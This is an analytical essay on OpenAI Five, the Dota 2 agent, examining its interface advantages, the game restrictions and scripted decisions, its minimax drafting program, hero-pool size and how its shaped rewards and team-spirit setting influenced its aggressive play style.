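The dispute began with the one-against-one bot. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* (2017) objected that the bot interface gave the program information such as the distance between characters. This information was especially valuable because the match used Shadow Fiend, a hero who depends on placing his attacks accurately.

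The criticism grew when OpenAI moved to the full team game. Canaan and colleagues cite an article in the technology publication Motherboard that called the agent's advantages "basically cheating". The article noted that tournaments had disqualified players for using programmable mice and argued that the agent should learn from images. Canaan and colleagues also discuss a blog post by Mike Cook, an AI researcher who liked the project overall. Cook pointed to moments when the agent interrupted a spell or combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people, despite its 200-millisecond reaction time.

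OpenAI used the game's data mainly because it wanted to study planning and decisions rather than vision, and because producing images for every training game would have required far more computing power. In June 2018 it estimated that producing them would take thousands of graphics processors, while it was training the agent on 256. Brockman also argued, in The Verge Today's *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches*, that complaints about the interface distracted from the agent's ability to plan over a whole game.

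Canaan and colleagues take the objections to this kind of research seriously but still defend it. Most people do not admire expert players for recognising patterns of pixels, and researchers who insisted on images would have to solve much of computer vision before they could study anything else about the game. Using images would not remove the agent's advantage either, because a program that reads the screen can still measure whether an enemy is within range of a spell much more accurately than a person can. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need an artificial player essentially equivalent to a human being.

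These are good reasons for the design, but they do not show that it had little effect on the results. Berner and colleagues write that they "do not believe" the differences "introduce significant bias" when comparing the agent with people, mainly because a human player could obtain all the same information. That argument is reasonable for a slow decision, such as whether to give up a lane, because the player has time to look around first. It is much less convincing for a fight that lasts a few seconds, since a player who stops to check five inventories may die before finishing.

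Access to all the data could also have helped with strategy. A player busy collecting gold may not notice an enemy crossing the far side of the map. The agent received that enemy's position as soon as any of its own units saw the enemy, and could then send heroes to the undefended lane before a human team noticed the opportunity.

Irpan thought that in the OG match the agent looked like a player with very good mechanics, whose best plays seemed extremely difficult but not impossible for a person. Even if he was right, a person who can make such a play once may not be able to make it in every fight. Irpan also reported that N0tail, a member of OG, believed the agent had exploitable flaws in how it played around vision. The agent may have been well informed about visible enemies and still poor at dealing with hidden ones.

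OpenAI could have measured the effect of the interface by letting the agent see only one screen of the map at a time, or by adding small random errors to its choice of targets, and then playing it against the same opponents. It could also have tested the pooling step by switching it off. Berner and colleagues report none of these experiments.

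## Which parts of Dota 2 were removed, restored or scripted?

In June 2018, OpenAI Five played a version of Dota 2 with no wards, no Roshan, no invisibility and only five heroes. By the time it played OG in April 2019, OpenAI had restored most of the missing features. The agent could still play only 17 heroes, neither team could use items that put extra units under a player's control, and scripts made four kinds of decision for the agent. OpenAI attributed most of the limits to unfinished engineering, but the limits also removed several good human tactics from the game.

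### The rules at four dates

OpenAI published the Benchmark rules in July 2018 and marked which earlier restrictions it had lifted. The June rules also appear on a blog page, *how to play ability draft with bots* (2021), in what seems to be a copy of OpenAI's project timeline. For the two later events, the best evidence is the lists of changes and matches that Berner and colleagues published.

| | 6 June 2018, internal matches | 5 August 2018, Benchmark | 22–23 August 2018, The International | 13 April 2019, OG |
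|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero pool | 5 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Line-ups | Mirror match: Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden, Lich | Draft in games 1 and 2; audience picked the agent's heroes in game 3 | Set in advance | Draft |
| Wards | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Roshan | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Invisibility | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Couriers per team | Five, invulnerable | Five, invulnerable | One, mortal | One, mortal |
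| Scan | Banned | Banned | Probably banned | Probably banned |
| Banned items | Divine Rapier, Bottle, Quelling Blade, Boots of Travel, Tome of Knowledge, Infused Raindrop | Divine Rapier, Bottle | Probably Divine Rapier, Bottle | Probably only those that create or control extra units |
| Illusions and summoned units | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The sources conflict on a few of these rules. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* reported that players could use Bottle at The International. But according to Berner and colleagues, the agent's support for Bottle was added on 12 October 2018 and for Divine Rapier on 28 November, so both items were probably still banned at the tournament in August.

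Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* listed both items as banned against OG, although the agent had supported them for months. Upcomer may have repeated an old rule, because Berner and colleagues name only two remaining limits on the final system, the hero pool and items that let a player control several units. Upcomer also listed Scan as banned. That is more likely to be right, because the agent's input included nothing about Scan, although it did include the state of the Glyph, a power that briefly protects a team's buildings.

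OpenAI appears to have lifted its bans on the other four items by the Benchmark. Berner and colleagues give no later date for lifting any of them. *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark*, a spectators' guide written the day before the match, describes Boots of Travel as restricted in earlier games.

The copied timeline also lists neutral creeps, runes and shrines (buildings that heal nearby heroes) as missing in June. It may be wrong to list all runes, because OpenAI wrote the same month that its heroes tried to steal their opponents' bounty runes, which give gold.

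### What the missing parts do in normal play

Wards were banned, so players had to guess more about what their opponents were doing, based on which enemies had disappeared from view. In the normal game, a ward beside the river can reveal enemies on their way to an ambush, and one near Roshan's lair can reveal a team fighting him. Teams also look for each other's wards and destroy them.

Killing Roshan helps a team that is ahead break into the enemy base. The holder of the Aegis can walk in, draw the defenders' strongest spells, die, and revive while those spells recharge. Paez, in *Elon Musk's OpenAI Dota Dreamteam Sounds Pretty Weak, Actually*, compared this to briefly having six players instead of five. But Roshan's lair has only one entrance, so a team attacking him can be trapped between him and five opponents. Teams therefore try to kill him in secret or just after winning a fight, while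 their opponents try to catch them doing it.

Players use invisibility to escape fights or approach enemies unseen, and their opponents have to buy items that reveal them. Scan lets a team check whether an enemy hero is in a chosen part of the map without sending anyone there. A mirror match removes the draft, so neither team can choose heroes to counter the other's.

Normally, five players share one courier, so they have to decide whose items come first, and an opponent who kills the courier interrupts all their deliveries. Five invulnerable couriers removed both problems. According to OpenAI, the constant supply of healing items also encouraged the agent to keep attacking. OpenAI's rules forbade players to use the couriers to scout or absorb attacks, since a unit that cannot die would be very good at both.

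The Game Haus (2019) instead explained the five couriers as a way to stop people from exploiting the agent by attacking something it did not control. This is plausible, because a script moved them. But a script also controlled the single mortal courier that OpenAI switched to on 18 August 2018, four days before The International.

Of the items banned in June, Boots of Travel probably mattered most. Heroes can use scrolls to teleport to their own team's buildings, but the boots also let them teleport to a friendly creep or hero. When a team is about to lose a fight, one player can teleport behind enemy lines and attack a building while the fight distracts the enemy. This tactic, called "ratting", works well against an opponent who attacks with all five heroes together, as OpenAI Five often did.

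The other banned items had narrower uses. Bottle lets a hero recover health and mana with fewer trips back to base. Quelling Blade makes last-hitting easier, Tome of Knowledge gives experience, and Infused Raindrop absorbs some magical damage. Divine Rapier, which a losing team may buy as a last gamble, adds a great deal of damage but drops when its holder dies, and either team can then pick it up.

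The agent did not always use restored features well. PC Gamer reported that at the Benchmark it lacked intuition about invisibility and wards, and its opponents escaped several fights by turning invisible. The Register described its heroes lingering outside Roshan's lair at The International.

### Controlling several units

Berner and colleagues excluded the Illusion Rune and three items: Manta Style, Helm of the Dominator and Necronomicon. The rune and Manta Style create illusions, copies of a hero that look real to opponents but are much weaker. Helm of the Dominator lets a player take over a neutral creep, and Necronomicon summons two creatures that fight for its owner.

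These extra units let one player deceive opponents and act in two places at once. If Sniper activates Manta Style as Lion attacks him, Lion sees three Snipers and may stun the wrong one. Sniper can also send the two illusions down an empty lane to kill creeps and threaten a tower while he stays with his team. The opponents have to send someone to stop them, perhaps without knowing whether the real Sniper is there. Sniper can also send an illusion into the fog to look for enemies, and he loses little if it dies.

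Without illusions or summoned creatures, a team that wanted to attack a second lane had to send a real hero, who might die there and could not help in the main fight. This made it harder to avoid the agent's group attacks and take undefended buildings elsewhere, a tactic called split pushing. In a Reddit thread about the OG match, the user aquamarlin391 called split pushing the typical counter to the agent's style and pointed out that the 17 heroes did not include the mobile ones who make it possible. The ban on extra units would also have made it harder to add heroes such as Phantom Lancer, who fights alongside many copies of himself.

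Berner and colleagues write that they left these items out to avoid the technical complexity of controlling multiple units. The agent was probably fast enough to control them. Its maximum was 450 actions a minute, so a hero and two illusions could each have had 150, about as many as the hero was already using.

The difficulty was in the network's inputs and outputs. The network never had to choose which unit should act, because it controlled only its own hero. For it to control other units, OpenAI would have had to add this choice and train the agent to make it.

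Rare actions were also hard to train. Berner and colleagues gave teleporting its own output for selecting a target, because combat spells were far more common and would otherwise have overridden what the network learned about teleporting. Orders to illusions, which exist only briefly, might have needed similar treatment. OpenAI would also have had to include enemy illusions in the input without revealing which hero was real.

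The Game Haus claimed instead that the rule against illusions was meant to stop the agent from having an unfair advantage. OpenAI's own explanation is more credible, and Upcomer also reported that the system did not yet know how to handle illusions. Still, a well-trained agent might have gained from them. It could have given three units separate, exact orders every second, while a person has to select each unit and would often send them all to the same place.

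The agent that played OG had trained in a game without illusions, so it would have had no experience with them if OG had been allowed to use them. In that match, the ban helped the agent more than it limited it.

### Why the restrictions lasted as long as they did

OpenAI said in June 2018 that most of the restrictions covered parts of the game it had not yet integrated. It acknowledged that wards and Roshan were central to professional play and said it was working to add them as soon as possible. It had added both by mid-July.

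Adding wards required changing the network as well as the rules. At first, the network used the same output to choose where to walk and where to place a ward, and the agent often dropped wards in the direction it seemed to be walking. OpenAI then made two copies of that output, one for each purpose, and continued training them separately, as it explained after the Benchmark.

Early versions of the agent always lost to Roshan, so they learned to avoid him, and later versions kept avoiding him even when they were strong enough to win. Berner and colleagues therefore gave him a random amount of health in each training game, from almost none to the full amount. This meant the agent sometimes met a Roshan it could kill easily and could learn that killing him was worthwhile.

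Buybacks, which let a dead hero pay to return, were harder to hand over to the network. A script originally decided when to use them. When OpenAI gave the network this decision all at once, it chose worse than the script had. Because both teams in self-play misused buybacks, the agent started adapting its whole strategy to games played that way. OpenAI then introduced the change gradually, from none of the training games to all of them, and went back whenever the agent's skill rating fell. Berner and colleagues date the change to 14 December 2018.

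The order in which OpenAI added features could also matter. After the OG match, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with all the final features. Its rating fell once it began using the item Divine Rapier, and it improved again when OpenAI repeated the experiment without that item.

Berner and colleagues suspect that Rapier, an item that can pass from one hero to another, makes rewards vary too much for the network to predict. The original agent did not have this problem, perhaps because its "team spirit" setting, which controls how much of each hero's reward is shared with its team, was already at its maximum. OpenAI did not plan the restrictions as a series of lessons, but adding Rapier late may have made training easier.

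### The decisions left to scripts

Scripts made more of the agent's decisions at the start of the project, and OpenAI handed these over to the network one by one. Berner and colleagues list four that remained scripted at the end:

- **Skill order.** Each time a hero gains a level, a player chooses which ability to improve. The agent followed a fixed schedule for each hero.
- **Item purchases.** The agent bought its main items in a fixed order for each hero. It also kept a set of consumable items in stock and replaced any it used, until a certain point in the game.
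- **Item swapping.** A hero can use six items at a time and carry up to three more in a backpack. A simple rule kept roughly the most valuable ones in use.
- **The courier.** A set of hand-written rules controlled its movements.

The network did influence some purchases. It predicted how each hero would rank in wealth within its team at the end of the game, and the script used these predictions to decide who should buy shared items such as wards. The script was based on human play, in which the poorest heroes traditionally buy these items.

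During training, OpenAI varied the skill and item orders so that the agent would meet opponents who made different choices. It randomly deleted items from a hero's list and inserted others according to how often people buy them for that hero. Berner and colleagues say this was the only part of the system that relied on data from human games.

### Did scripting help the agent?

Scripts gave the agent human knowledge that it would otherwise have had to learn. Berner and colleagues call their standard item lists "carefully crafted" and thank Michael Cohen, known as Tortedelini, for guides and builds. They also credit Adam Michalik with a strategy for saving gold for buybacks. Learning to buy items from scratch would have been difficult because the game has hundreds of them and a poor purchase may not obviously hurt a team until much later.

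The scripts also reduced the number of decisions the network had to make. Human players have to manage shopping and deliveries while playing, perhaps as an enemy approaches. OpenAI Five's heroes could keep fighting because a script controlled the courier.

The disadvantage of fixed item lists was that the agent could not adapt its purchases to its opponents. A professional facing several heroes with stuns may buy Black King Bar early and delay an item that increases damage, but the agent would buy both in the usual order. Until 14 December 2018, the network did not receive the name of the next item its hero would buy, so it could not easily plan around the purchase.

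After the losses at The International, OpenAI said it needed to remove the last scripted logic, train the agent more and fix bugs. Berner and colleagues believe that the agent could have become better without the scripts, but they stopped removing them once it was beating the best players.

OpenAI did not test this belief by comparing scripted and learned versions of the same decision at full strength. The agent's rating began rising faster around the time the network took over buybacks. But OpenAI had also moved to a major new version of Dota 2 and was rating older agents under the final rules, which put those agents at a disadvantage, so the buyback change may have had little to do with the faster rise.

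On balance, the scripts probably helped the agent that beat OG. They gave it sensible items and skills, which removed a possible weakness but gave it no advantage over professionals, who also choose these well. A network that had mastered these decisions might have played better still, but the first attempt with buybacks suggests that it could have played worse for some time. The agent's items are not evidence of strategy it had learned.

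### A game the champions did not normally play

Critics argued from the start that OpenAI was not playing real Dota. In June 2018, Paez wrote that the agent had been "training on easy mode" and stressed that even average players use wards and fight Roshan. OpenAI restored both within weeks. The Motherboard article that accused the agent of "basically cheating" also attributed the Benchmark win to "significant guardrails", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating*.

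In April 2019, the remaining objection was mainly about preparation. Professionals normally play Captains Mode, in which they draft from more than 100 heroes. Ramadani noted in *OpenAI next TI champions?* that the OG series did not use that format. In the Reddit thread, the user atlatic argued that professional teams would have to practise the 17-hero game to understand it, but had little reason to do so while tournaments with real prize money used the normal rules. Atlatic suggested that they would need a prize of perhaps $1 million to take it seriously. The agent, by contrast, had trained only in restricted versions of the game.

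OG had one advantage in preparation, because OpenAI moved the agent to version 7.21d, the one used in the match, only eight days beforehand. But even a major update leaves most of the game intact, whereas limiting the pool to 17 heroes removes most of the combinations that professionals know how to play.

Another user in the thread defended the result by citing the project's progress since its one-against-one game with a single hero. That progress is good evidence that OpenAI's methods were improving, but it doesn't address atlatic's point that nobody yet knew how well professionals could play the 17-hero game if they practised it. OpenAI had written in June 2018 that its limited set of heroes made the game very different from Dota at the highest level, though closer to ordinary public games.

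## How much did the small hero pool and the draft help?

OpenAI Five chose its heroes with a program that compared every possible pair of line-ups, which was practical only because the pool was so small. Drafting this way gave it a large advantage at the Benchmark in August 2018. By the following winter it was beating professional teams without that advantage, though the pool was still small. OpenAI tried to teach it more heroes, but it did not reach professional level with them in time for the OG match.

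### Counting the line-ups

A team can choose five heroes from 17 in 6,188 ways, which leaves its opponents 792 ways to choose five from the remaining 12. Multiplying the two gives the total that Berner and colleagues report:

C(17,5) × C(12,5) = 6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896

With all 117 heroes, the same calculation gives:

C(117,5) × C(112,5) ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁶

The full game therefore has about 4.6 billion times as many match-ups (pairs of line-ups) as the restricted one. Irpan got 9,801,792 for the 17 heroes because he also counted which side of the map each team played on.

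OpenAI trained the agent on games in which both teams had random line-ups from the pool. Its 45,000 years of experience equal roughly 500 million games if each lasted 45 minutes. That is enough to play most of the 4.9 million match-ups many times, although the pool changed during training and the agent played many of these games while it was still weak. In the full game, 500 million games would cover at most one match-up in about 40 million.

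This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a player can handle an exact match-up without having seen it before. Much of what a player needs to know concerns two heroes at a time, such as whether Lion's stun lasts long enough for Sniper to kill the target. The number of pairs rises only from 136 with 17 heroes to 6,786 with 117, a factor of 50. Over 500 million games, each pair would have played on the same team about 74 million times with the smaller pool and about 1.5 million times with the larger one. The agent would have practiced each pair much less with the larger pool, but still far more than any person could.

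Professionals had the opposite problem, because they had learned to use these 17 heroes in a game with 100 others. Only 2 per cent of the hero pairs they might have studied were still available, and the best counter to a given hero was probably often one of the 100 excluded heroes. Irpan pointed out that the agent's strategies might not carry over to full Dota for the same reason.

After the OG match, N0tail said that his team would surely win at least one of five more games, and would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50. Irpan quotes this as evidence of how quickly people learn from a few examples. The prediction is one player's guess, and the extra games would have taught OG about both the agent's habits and the 17-hero game.

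### How the program chose heroes

The network that played the game did not learn to draft. In late June 2018, OpenAI added an output to it that estimated the team's chance of winning, to see what the network was predicting. OpenAI later realised that this output could also rate a draft, and built the drafting program in a week.

The network learned to make this estimate through self-play. At the end of a game, the target was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. But the training data arrived in segments of about half a minute, and most segments ended long before the game did. For those, Berner and colleagues used the network's own estimate at the end of the segment as the target. Suppose the network has learned that a team attacking the enemy ancient nearly always wins. A segment that ends with such an attack then gets a target close to 1, so the network learns to give a high estimate half a minute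 earlier too. Over many games, the results come to influence even the estimates it makes in the opening.

In their first moments, games differ mainly in which heroes are playing, so the network's estimate at that point measures the strength of the match-up. For the Benchmark, when the pool had 18 heroes and about 11 million match-ups, OpenAI made an artificial opening frame for each match-up and recorded the estimate. The later version used the first few frames of every match-up.

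The program then used this table to work backwards from the end of the draft. With one pick left, it could look up every match-up that the pick would complete and find the best one for the team choosing. This gave each of those positions a value, which it could use to evaluate positions with two picks left, and so on back to the start. At each turn it chose the hero that would give the best result if the opponents made their best reply, a method called minimax.

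Suppose the program can pick Sniper or Lion, and its opponents have two possible replies to each. After Sniper, its chance of winning would be 58 or 54 per cent, depending on the reply. After Lion, it would be 66 or 49 per cent. Lion has the higher average, but the program picks Sniper because its worst case is 54 per cent, compared with 49 for Lion.

Because of the search, the agent didn't need time to choose its picks during the draft. The Game Haus reports that when a host asked why it paused between picks, OpenAI developer Brooke Chan laughed and said the pauses were artificial, added so that the human players would not feel rushed.

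A table like this would not work for the full game. At a million match-ups per second, a computer could fill the 17-hero table in five seconds, but the table for 117 heroes would take about 700 years. Irpan thought a full pool would require a system that learned to draft. He considered this possible, but a further obstacle for a project that was already expensive.

### The draft for game 1 against OG

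Before anyone had picked a hero, the program estimated that OpenAI Five had a 52.8 per cent chance of winning game 1. When OG picked Earthshaker, the estimate rose by 12.3 percentage points to 65.1 per cent. The first estimate already assumed that OG would make the best possible pick, so the increase shows how much worse the program rated Earthshaker than OG's best option.

OG's second and third picks raised the estimate slightly, and the last two left it unchanged. The Game Haus reports figures slightly different from those in the broadcast, with 64.3 per cent after Earthshaker and 67.6 per cent at the end of the draft. Earthshaker accounted for most of the change in both sets of figures.

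Earthshaker was less clearly a mistake for OG. The program's estimates were for games between copies of OpenAI Five, so 65.1 per cent was the agent's chance of beating another copy of itself. Unlike OG's players, the agent had trouble with Earthshaker's Fissure, so a copy that received him played him badly and he appeared in the table as a weak hero.

The same problem affects OG's fourth pick, Riki. Berner and colleagues note that people and OpenAI Five play him very differently, yet the program rated him the best choice available. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG had built an unorthodox line-up, with Riki in the middle lane, to exploit what it saw as OpenAI Five's weaknesses against early ambushes and randomness. The program's estimate was based on self-play, so it could not reflect such a plan.

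If the final estimate was right, though, the draft gave OpenAI Five an advantage before the game started. Assuming the second draft was as favourable as the first, a 67.6 per cent chance of winning each game would mean beating an equally skilled team 2–0 about 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if each game were a coin toss. The score alone is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI Five played better than OG once the games began.

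### The Benchmark

The three Benchmark games show how much the line-ups could matter.

| Game | Who chose the agent's heroes | Estimate after the draft | Result for the agent | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafting program | 95% | Won | 21:37 |
| 2 | Drafting program | 76.2% | Won | 24:53 |
| 3 | Audience | 2.9% | Lost | 35:47 |

Human observers thought the line-ups in game 1 were about even, according to OpenAI, but the human team destroyed no towers in that game. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's bot handily beat a team of professional Dota players* reported that the team destroyed one in game 2.

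In game 3, the audience deliberately gave the agent what GosuGamers' *Bots decimate Humans in the OpenAI exhibition match* called a "greedy, all-core draft". Cores are heroes who need a lot of gold to become strong. A normal team combines them with supports, who need less gold and help the cores survive the early game. Five cores compete for the same gold and have no supports to protect them. The agent's estimate of its chance of winning peaked at 17 per cent during the game, and it never fully recovered.

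If the humans at the Benchmark had played exactly as well as OpenAI Five, and its estimates were accurate, it would have won the first two games and lost the third about 70 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.762 × 0.971). The results therefore fit a match between two equally good teams, one of which had drafted much better. They also fit the explanation that OpenAI Five played better. If the observers were right that the line-ups in game 1 were even, its quick win is evidence for this.

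Fogged, one of the human players, thought the draft was important. He told PC Gamer that his team would have "probably a five percent chance" if the agent drafted, and that a game that started at fifty-fifty would be "the coolest game ever". MoonMeander expected professionals to lose a few games at The International before they worked out the agent's draft and strategies.

The drafting program was not enough for OpenAI Five to beat a top professional team that month. Four days after the Benchmark, OpenAI Five drafted in all three games of a private series against Team Secret but won only the first, in 17 minutes.

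At The International, OpenAI used line-ups from a third party. These were meant to be evenly matched, and a coin toss decided the sides (gabhernandez, 2018, *Dota 2 pros defeat advanced AI, save humanity*). OpenAI Five lost both games, although OpenAI said it had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes. Not drafting its own heroes may have contributed to the losses, but its opponents were also much stronger than those at the Benchmark, and it had only just switched to a single courier.

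### Games it won without drafting

Over the next six months, OpenAI arranged private games that came closer to separating the effect of the draft from the effect of the play. Berner and colleagues list ten games against three professional teams, and OpenAI Five won them all.

| Opponent | How the teams got their heroes | Length of each game |
|---|---|---|
| Team Lithium, 5 October 2018 | Pre-set line-ups from The International | 48:57, 48:16 |
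| Team Lithium, 5 October 2018 | Draft | 31:33 |
| SG Esports, 16 January 2019 | Pre-set line-ups from The International | 24:29 |
| SG Esports, 16 January 2019 | Draft | 25:08 |
| SG Esports, 16 January 2019 | Mirror match | 27:36, 25:30 |
| Alliance, 1 February 2019 | Draft | 17:11, 31:33 |
| Alliance, 1 February 2019 | Reverse draft | 28:16 |

Six of these games did not use an ordinary draft. The two mirror matches are the best test of the agent's play apart from the draft, since neither team could have a better line-up. Berner and colleagues do not explain "reverse drafted", but it probably means that the teams drafted and then swapped line-ups. If so, the agent beat Alliance using the heroes that Alliance had picked for itself, while Alliance played the heroes that the agent's own program had picked.

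Six games is a small sample, but a team with a 60 per cent chance in each would win all six only about 5 per cent of the time. The game lengths suggest that the draft still made winning easier against Team Lithium, as the games with pre-set line-ups lasted over 48 minutes and the drafted one only 31. But against SG Esports three months later, the drafted game was no shorter than the one with a pre-set line-up.

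By early 2019, OpenAI Five could beat professional teams without a better line-up. The draft alone is therefore unlikely to explain its win over OG, though OG may have been a stronger opponent than these three teams. The private games are much weaker evidence about the effect of the small pool. Both teams had the same heroes in a mirror match, but the professionals still lacked the agent's millions of games of practice with them and could not pick heroes outside the pool that they might have preferred.

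Teams drafted heroes again in the public Arena that April, and some human teams quit as soon as they saw an unfavourable draft. Of the agent's 7,215 wins, 3,140 came from abandoned games, including those that people left later because they were losing. Excluding all abandoned games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent. Excluding them does not completely remove the effect of the draft, since the teams that stayed may have had better line-ups than those that left.

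### Could it have learned more heroes?

Berner and colleagues tested the effect of the pool's size by training separate agents with different numbers of heroes, including 5, 17 and 80. Each agent trained with random line-ups from its own pool, but the researchers tested all of them in games that used only the five heroes in the smallest pool. They compared how quickly the agents reached given skill ratings.

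The agent with 80 heroes progressed at about 0.8 times the speed of the one with 17. Berner and colleagues describe this as 20 per cent slower and suggest that an agent with the larger pool might reach a similar high level with about 20 per cent more training. At 0.8 times the speed, the same progress would take 25 per cent more training (1 / 0.8 = 1.25).

This is a small slowdown for so many extra heroes. A given hero appeared on a team in 29 per cent of games with the 17-hero pool, but in only 6 per cent with 80. The second agent therefore had less than a quarter of the practice with each test hero, yet it learned to play them almost as quickly. Much of what it learned with other heroes, such as how to collect gold or when to retreat, must have been useful for these five as well.

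The test did not measure how well the agent played the other 75 heroes, some of whom may be much harder than the five tested. It also covered only early training, and Berner and colleagues warn that the slowdown could become worse later. A beginner can improve by learning general skills, but an agent close to professional level may have to learn the details of each hero separately. The results were also somewhat noisy. The agent with only five heroes did very badly at first, which the researchers attributed to some instability in that run but did not investigate in detail.

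OpenAI had less success expanding its main agent's hero pool. Training had slowed very little when the pool grew from 5 heroes to 18, so after The International the team put a lot of effort into adding more and spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25. According to OpenAI, the new heroes reached a matchmaking rating of about 5,000, better than about 95 per cent of Dota players but well below professional level. They were still improving, but too slowly to be ready for the OG match.

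OpenAI had not investigated the cause by April 2019. It suggested that the network might be too small, that the expanded pool might need better matchmaking in training, or that new heroes might need more time to catch up with the old ones. The last two explanations would not apply to the agent with 80 heroes, because it began learning all of them at once. The main agent, however, had to learn each added hero alongside heroes it had been playing for months. A team with a badly played hero may lose no matter what that hero does, which makes it hard to tell the hero's good actions from its bad ones.

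An update to the game could make even a familiar hero a problem. Lich had been in the pool since the first five-hero games, but OpenAI removed him after Valve changed his abilities significantly in version 7.20. This reduced the pool from 18 heroes to 17. A professional team also has to relearn a hero after such a change, but it can choose another from more than a hundred in the meantime.

The best test would have been to train a new agent from scratch with a large hero pool and as much computing power as the main agent. OpenAI's second agent, Rerun, started from scratch, but with the same 17 heroes.

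## Did training teach it to plan, or only to fight well?

OpenAI Five learned to make choices that helped it minutes later, so training taught it more than how to fight. There is no good evidence that it planned in the stronger sense of comparing possible futures before acting. Its early group attacks are weak evidence about its strategic ability, because OpenAI's rewards and one of its courier rules favoured them.

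### What the agent earned rewards for

A reward for winning alone would arrive once in about 20,000 decisions and would not indicate which of them had mattered. Berner and colleagues therefore also rewarded intermediate results that players generally consider good. The team chose these "shaped" rewards at the start of the project from its own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later. The main ones were:

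| Event | Reward | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | All five heroes |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to zero | 5 | All five heroes |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | All five heroes |
| Taking the Aegis | 5 | All five heroes |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who gained it |
| Gaining 100 experience | 0.2 | The hero who gained it |
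| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6, plus the rewards for the gold and experience gained | The killer |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |

OpenAI made the separate reward for a kill negative to reduce the total reward for a kill, which already brings a lot of gold and experience.

These rewards favoured group attacks on buildings. Destroying an outer tower earned each hero 2.25, the same as gaining 375 gold. Ignoring experience, five heroes who left their creeps to destroy a tower gained more reward than they lost if each missed less than 375 gold. Two-thirds of the tower's reward arrived gradually as it lost health, so the attackers earned some reward for damaging it even if the defenders drove them off.

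A hero also lost reward when its health fell and regained it by healing. It lost 0.56 when it dropped from full health to half, and another 1.44 when it dropped from half to zero. A hero could therefore take a fair amount of damage in an attack and lose little reward, provided it survived.

OpenAI then subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's own. If both teams collected the same amount of gold, neither gained any net reward from it, and a team gained as much by reducing its opponents' income as by increasing its own.

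### Team spirit

OpenAI shared the rewards among teammates to a degree that it could adjust. In the formula that Berner and colleagues give, ρᵢ is the reward hero *i* earned, ρ̄ is the average for the team, and τ is the team spirit, a number from 0 to 1:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

With a team spirit of 0, each hero keeps its own reward. With 1, every hero receives the average.

Suppose Lion can hold off the enemy by dying, which lowers his own reward by 1 and raises each of his four teammates' rewards by 0.5. When team spirit is 0, Lion receives −1, so training makes the sacrifice less likely. When it is 1, he receives the team's average, (4 × 0.5 − 1)/5 = 0.2, and training makes the sacrifice more likely. His reward for the sacrifice becomes positive when team spirit passes about 0.83.

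Sharing rewards also made buildings more attractive relative to a hero's own gold. At a team spirit of 1, a hero received only a fifth of the reward for gold it collected, but the full reward for a tower. An outer tower was then worth as much to a hero as collecting 1,875 gold.

OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 over the main training run. In short experiments, agents with a team spirit of 0 learned fastest at first, but agents with 0.5 soon did better. Berner and colleagues explain that individual rewards give each hero a clearer signal while it is learning the mechanics and tactics of fighting. They expected 1 to be best later, but the experiments ended too early to test this.

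### Why early gains were worth more

Every reward except the one for winning also shrank as a game went on. OpenAI multiplied it by

0.6^(T/10 min)

where *T* is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.36 after 20 minutes and 0.13 after 40. An outer tower that would have been worth 2.25 at the start was therefore worth 0.81 after 20 minutes and 0.29 after 40.

OpenAI introduced this factor to correct for rewards that grow during a game, not to encourage early attacks. Heroes become much more powerful as a game goes on, so its later stages produce far more gold, kills and other rewarded events. Berner and colleagues write that, without a correction, training would focus on those stages and ignore the opening.

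The factor nevertheless gave the agent a reason to attack early. A tower can fall only once, and destroying it 10 minutes into the game earned a reward of 1.35, compared with 0.81 at 20 minutes. A team that spent those ten minutes collecting gold for a stronger attack had to make up the difference through other rewards.

Late in the game, the same factor encouraged OpenAI Five to finish. The reward for gold shrank over time while the reward for winning stayed the same, so a win was worth 833 gold per hero at the start and about 6,400 after 40 minutes.

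Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably influenced the agent's style, but they did not publish a run without the time factor, so the size of its effect is unknown. OpenAI at one point suspected that the intermediate rewards were too large. After the agent's first defeat at The International, Filip Wolski, one of its developers, told The Register that the team had decided to lower them. The agent lost again the next day, but a day of training was too short to show whether the change helped.

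The team discovered by accident that the agent could win more often with almost no change in its reward. While debugging the network, a team member replaced 128 of its learned parameters with zeros, and the modified agent won about 55 per cent of its games against the original. According to Berner and colleagues, its shaped reward had hardly changed, which may be why training had not produced the improvement.

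### Couriers and the group of five

OpenAI traced the agent's "signature high-pressure playstyle" to a rule, in force until August 2018, that gave each hero its own invulnerable courier. The couriers kept bringing healing items to the front, so a badly hurt hero could continue towards the enemy base instead of abandoning the attack to heal, as it usually has to in the normal game.

Both teams had these couriers in training, but the attackers probably gained more from them. Defenders fight close to their own base and can return there quickly, while attackers have a long walk back.

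This explanation is plausible, though OpenAI did not publish a comparison between agents trained with one courier and with five. The agent that played OG still relied heavily on group battles after almost eight months of training with a single courier. OpenAI's account could still be right, because each version of the agent started from the previous version's parameters and could have kept the habit after its original cause was gone. Rerun was trained from scratch with a single courier, so its play could have shown whether the habit was left over from earlier training, but Berner and colleagues do not describe how it fought.

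At one stage of training, OpenAI Five kept all five heroes together in a single lane and fought anyone who approached. This brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the gold and experience available in the other two lanes. Training could easily get stuck there because a hero who left the group alone might die, and its four teammates would be weaker without it. Spreading out helped only if several heroes changed their behaviour together.

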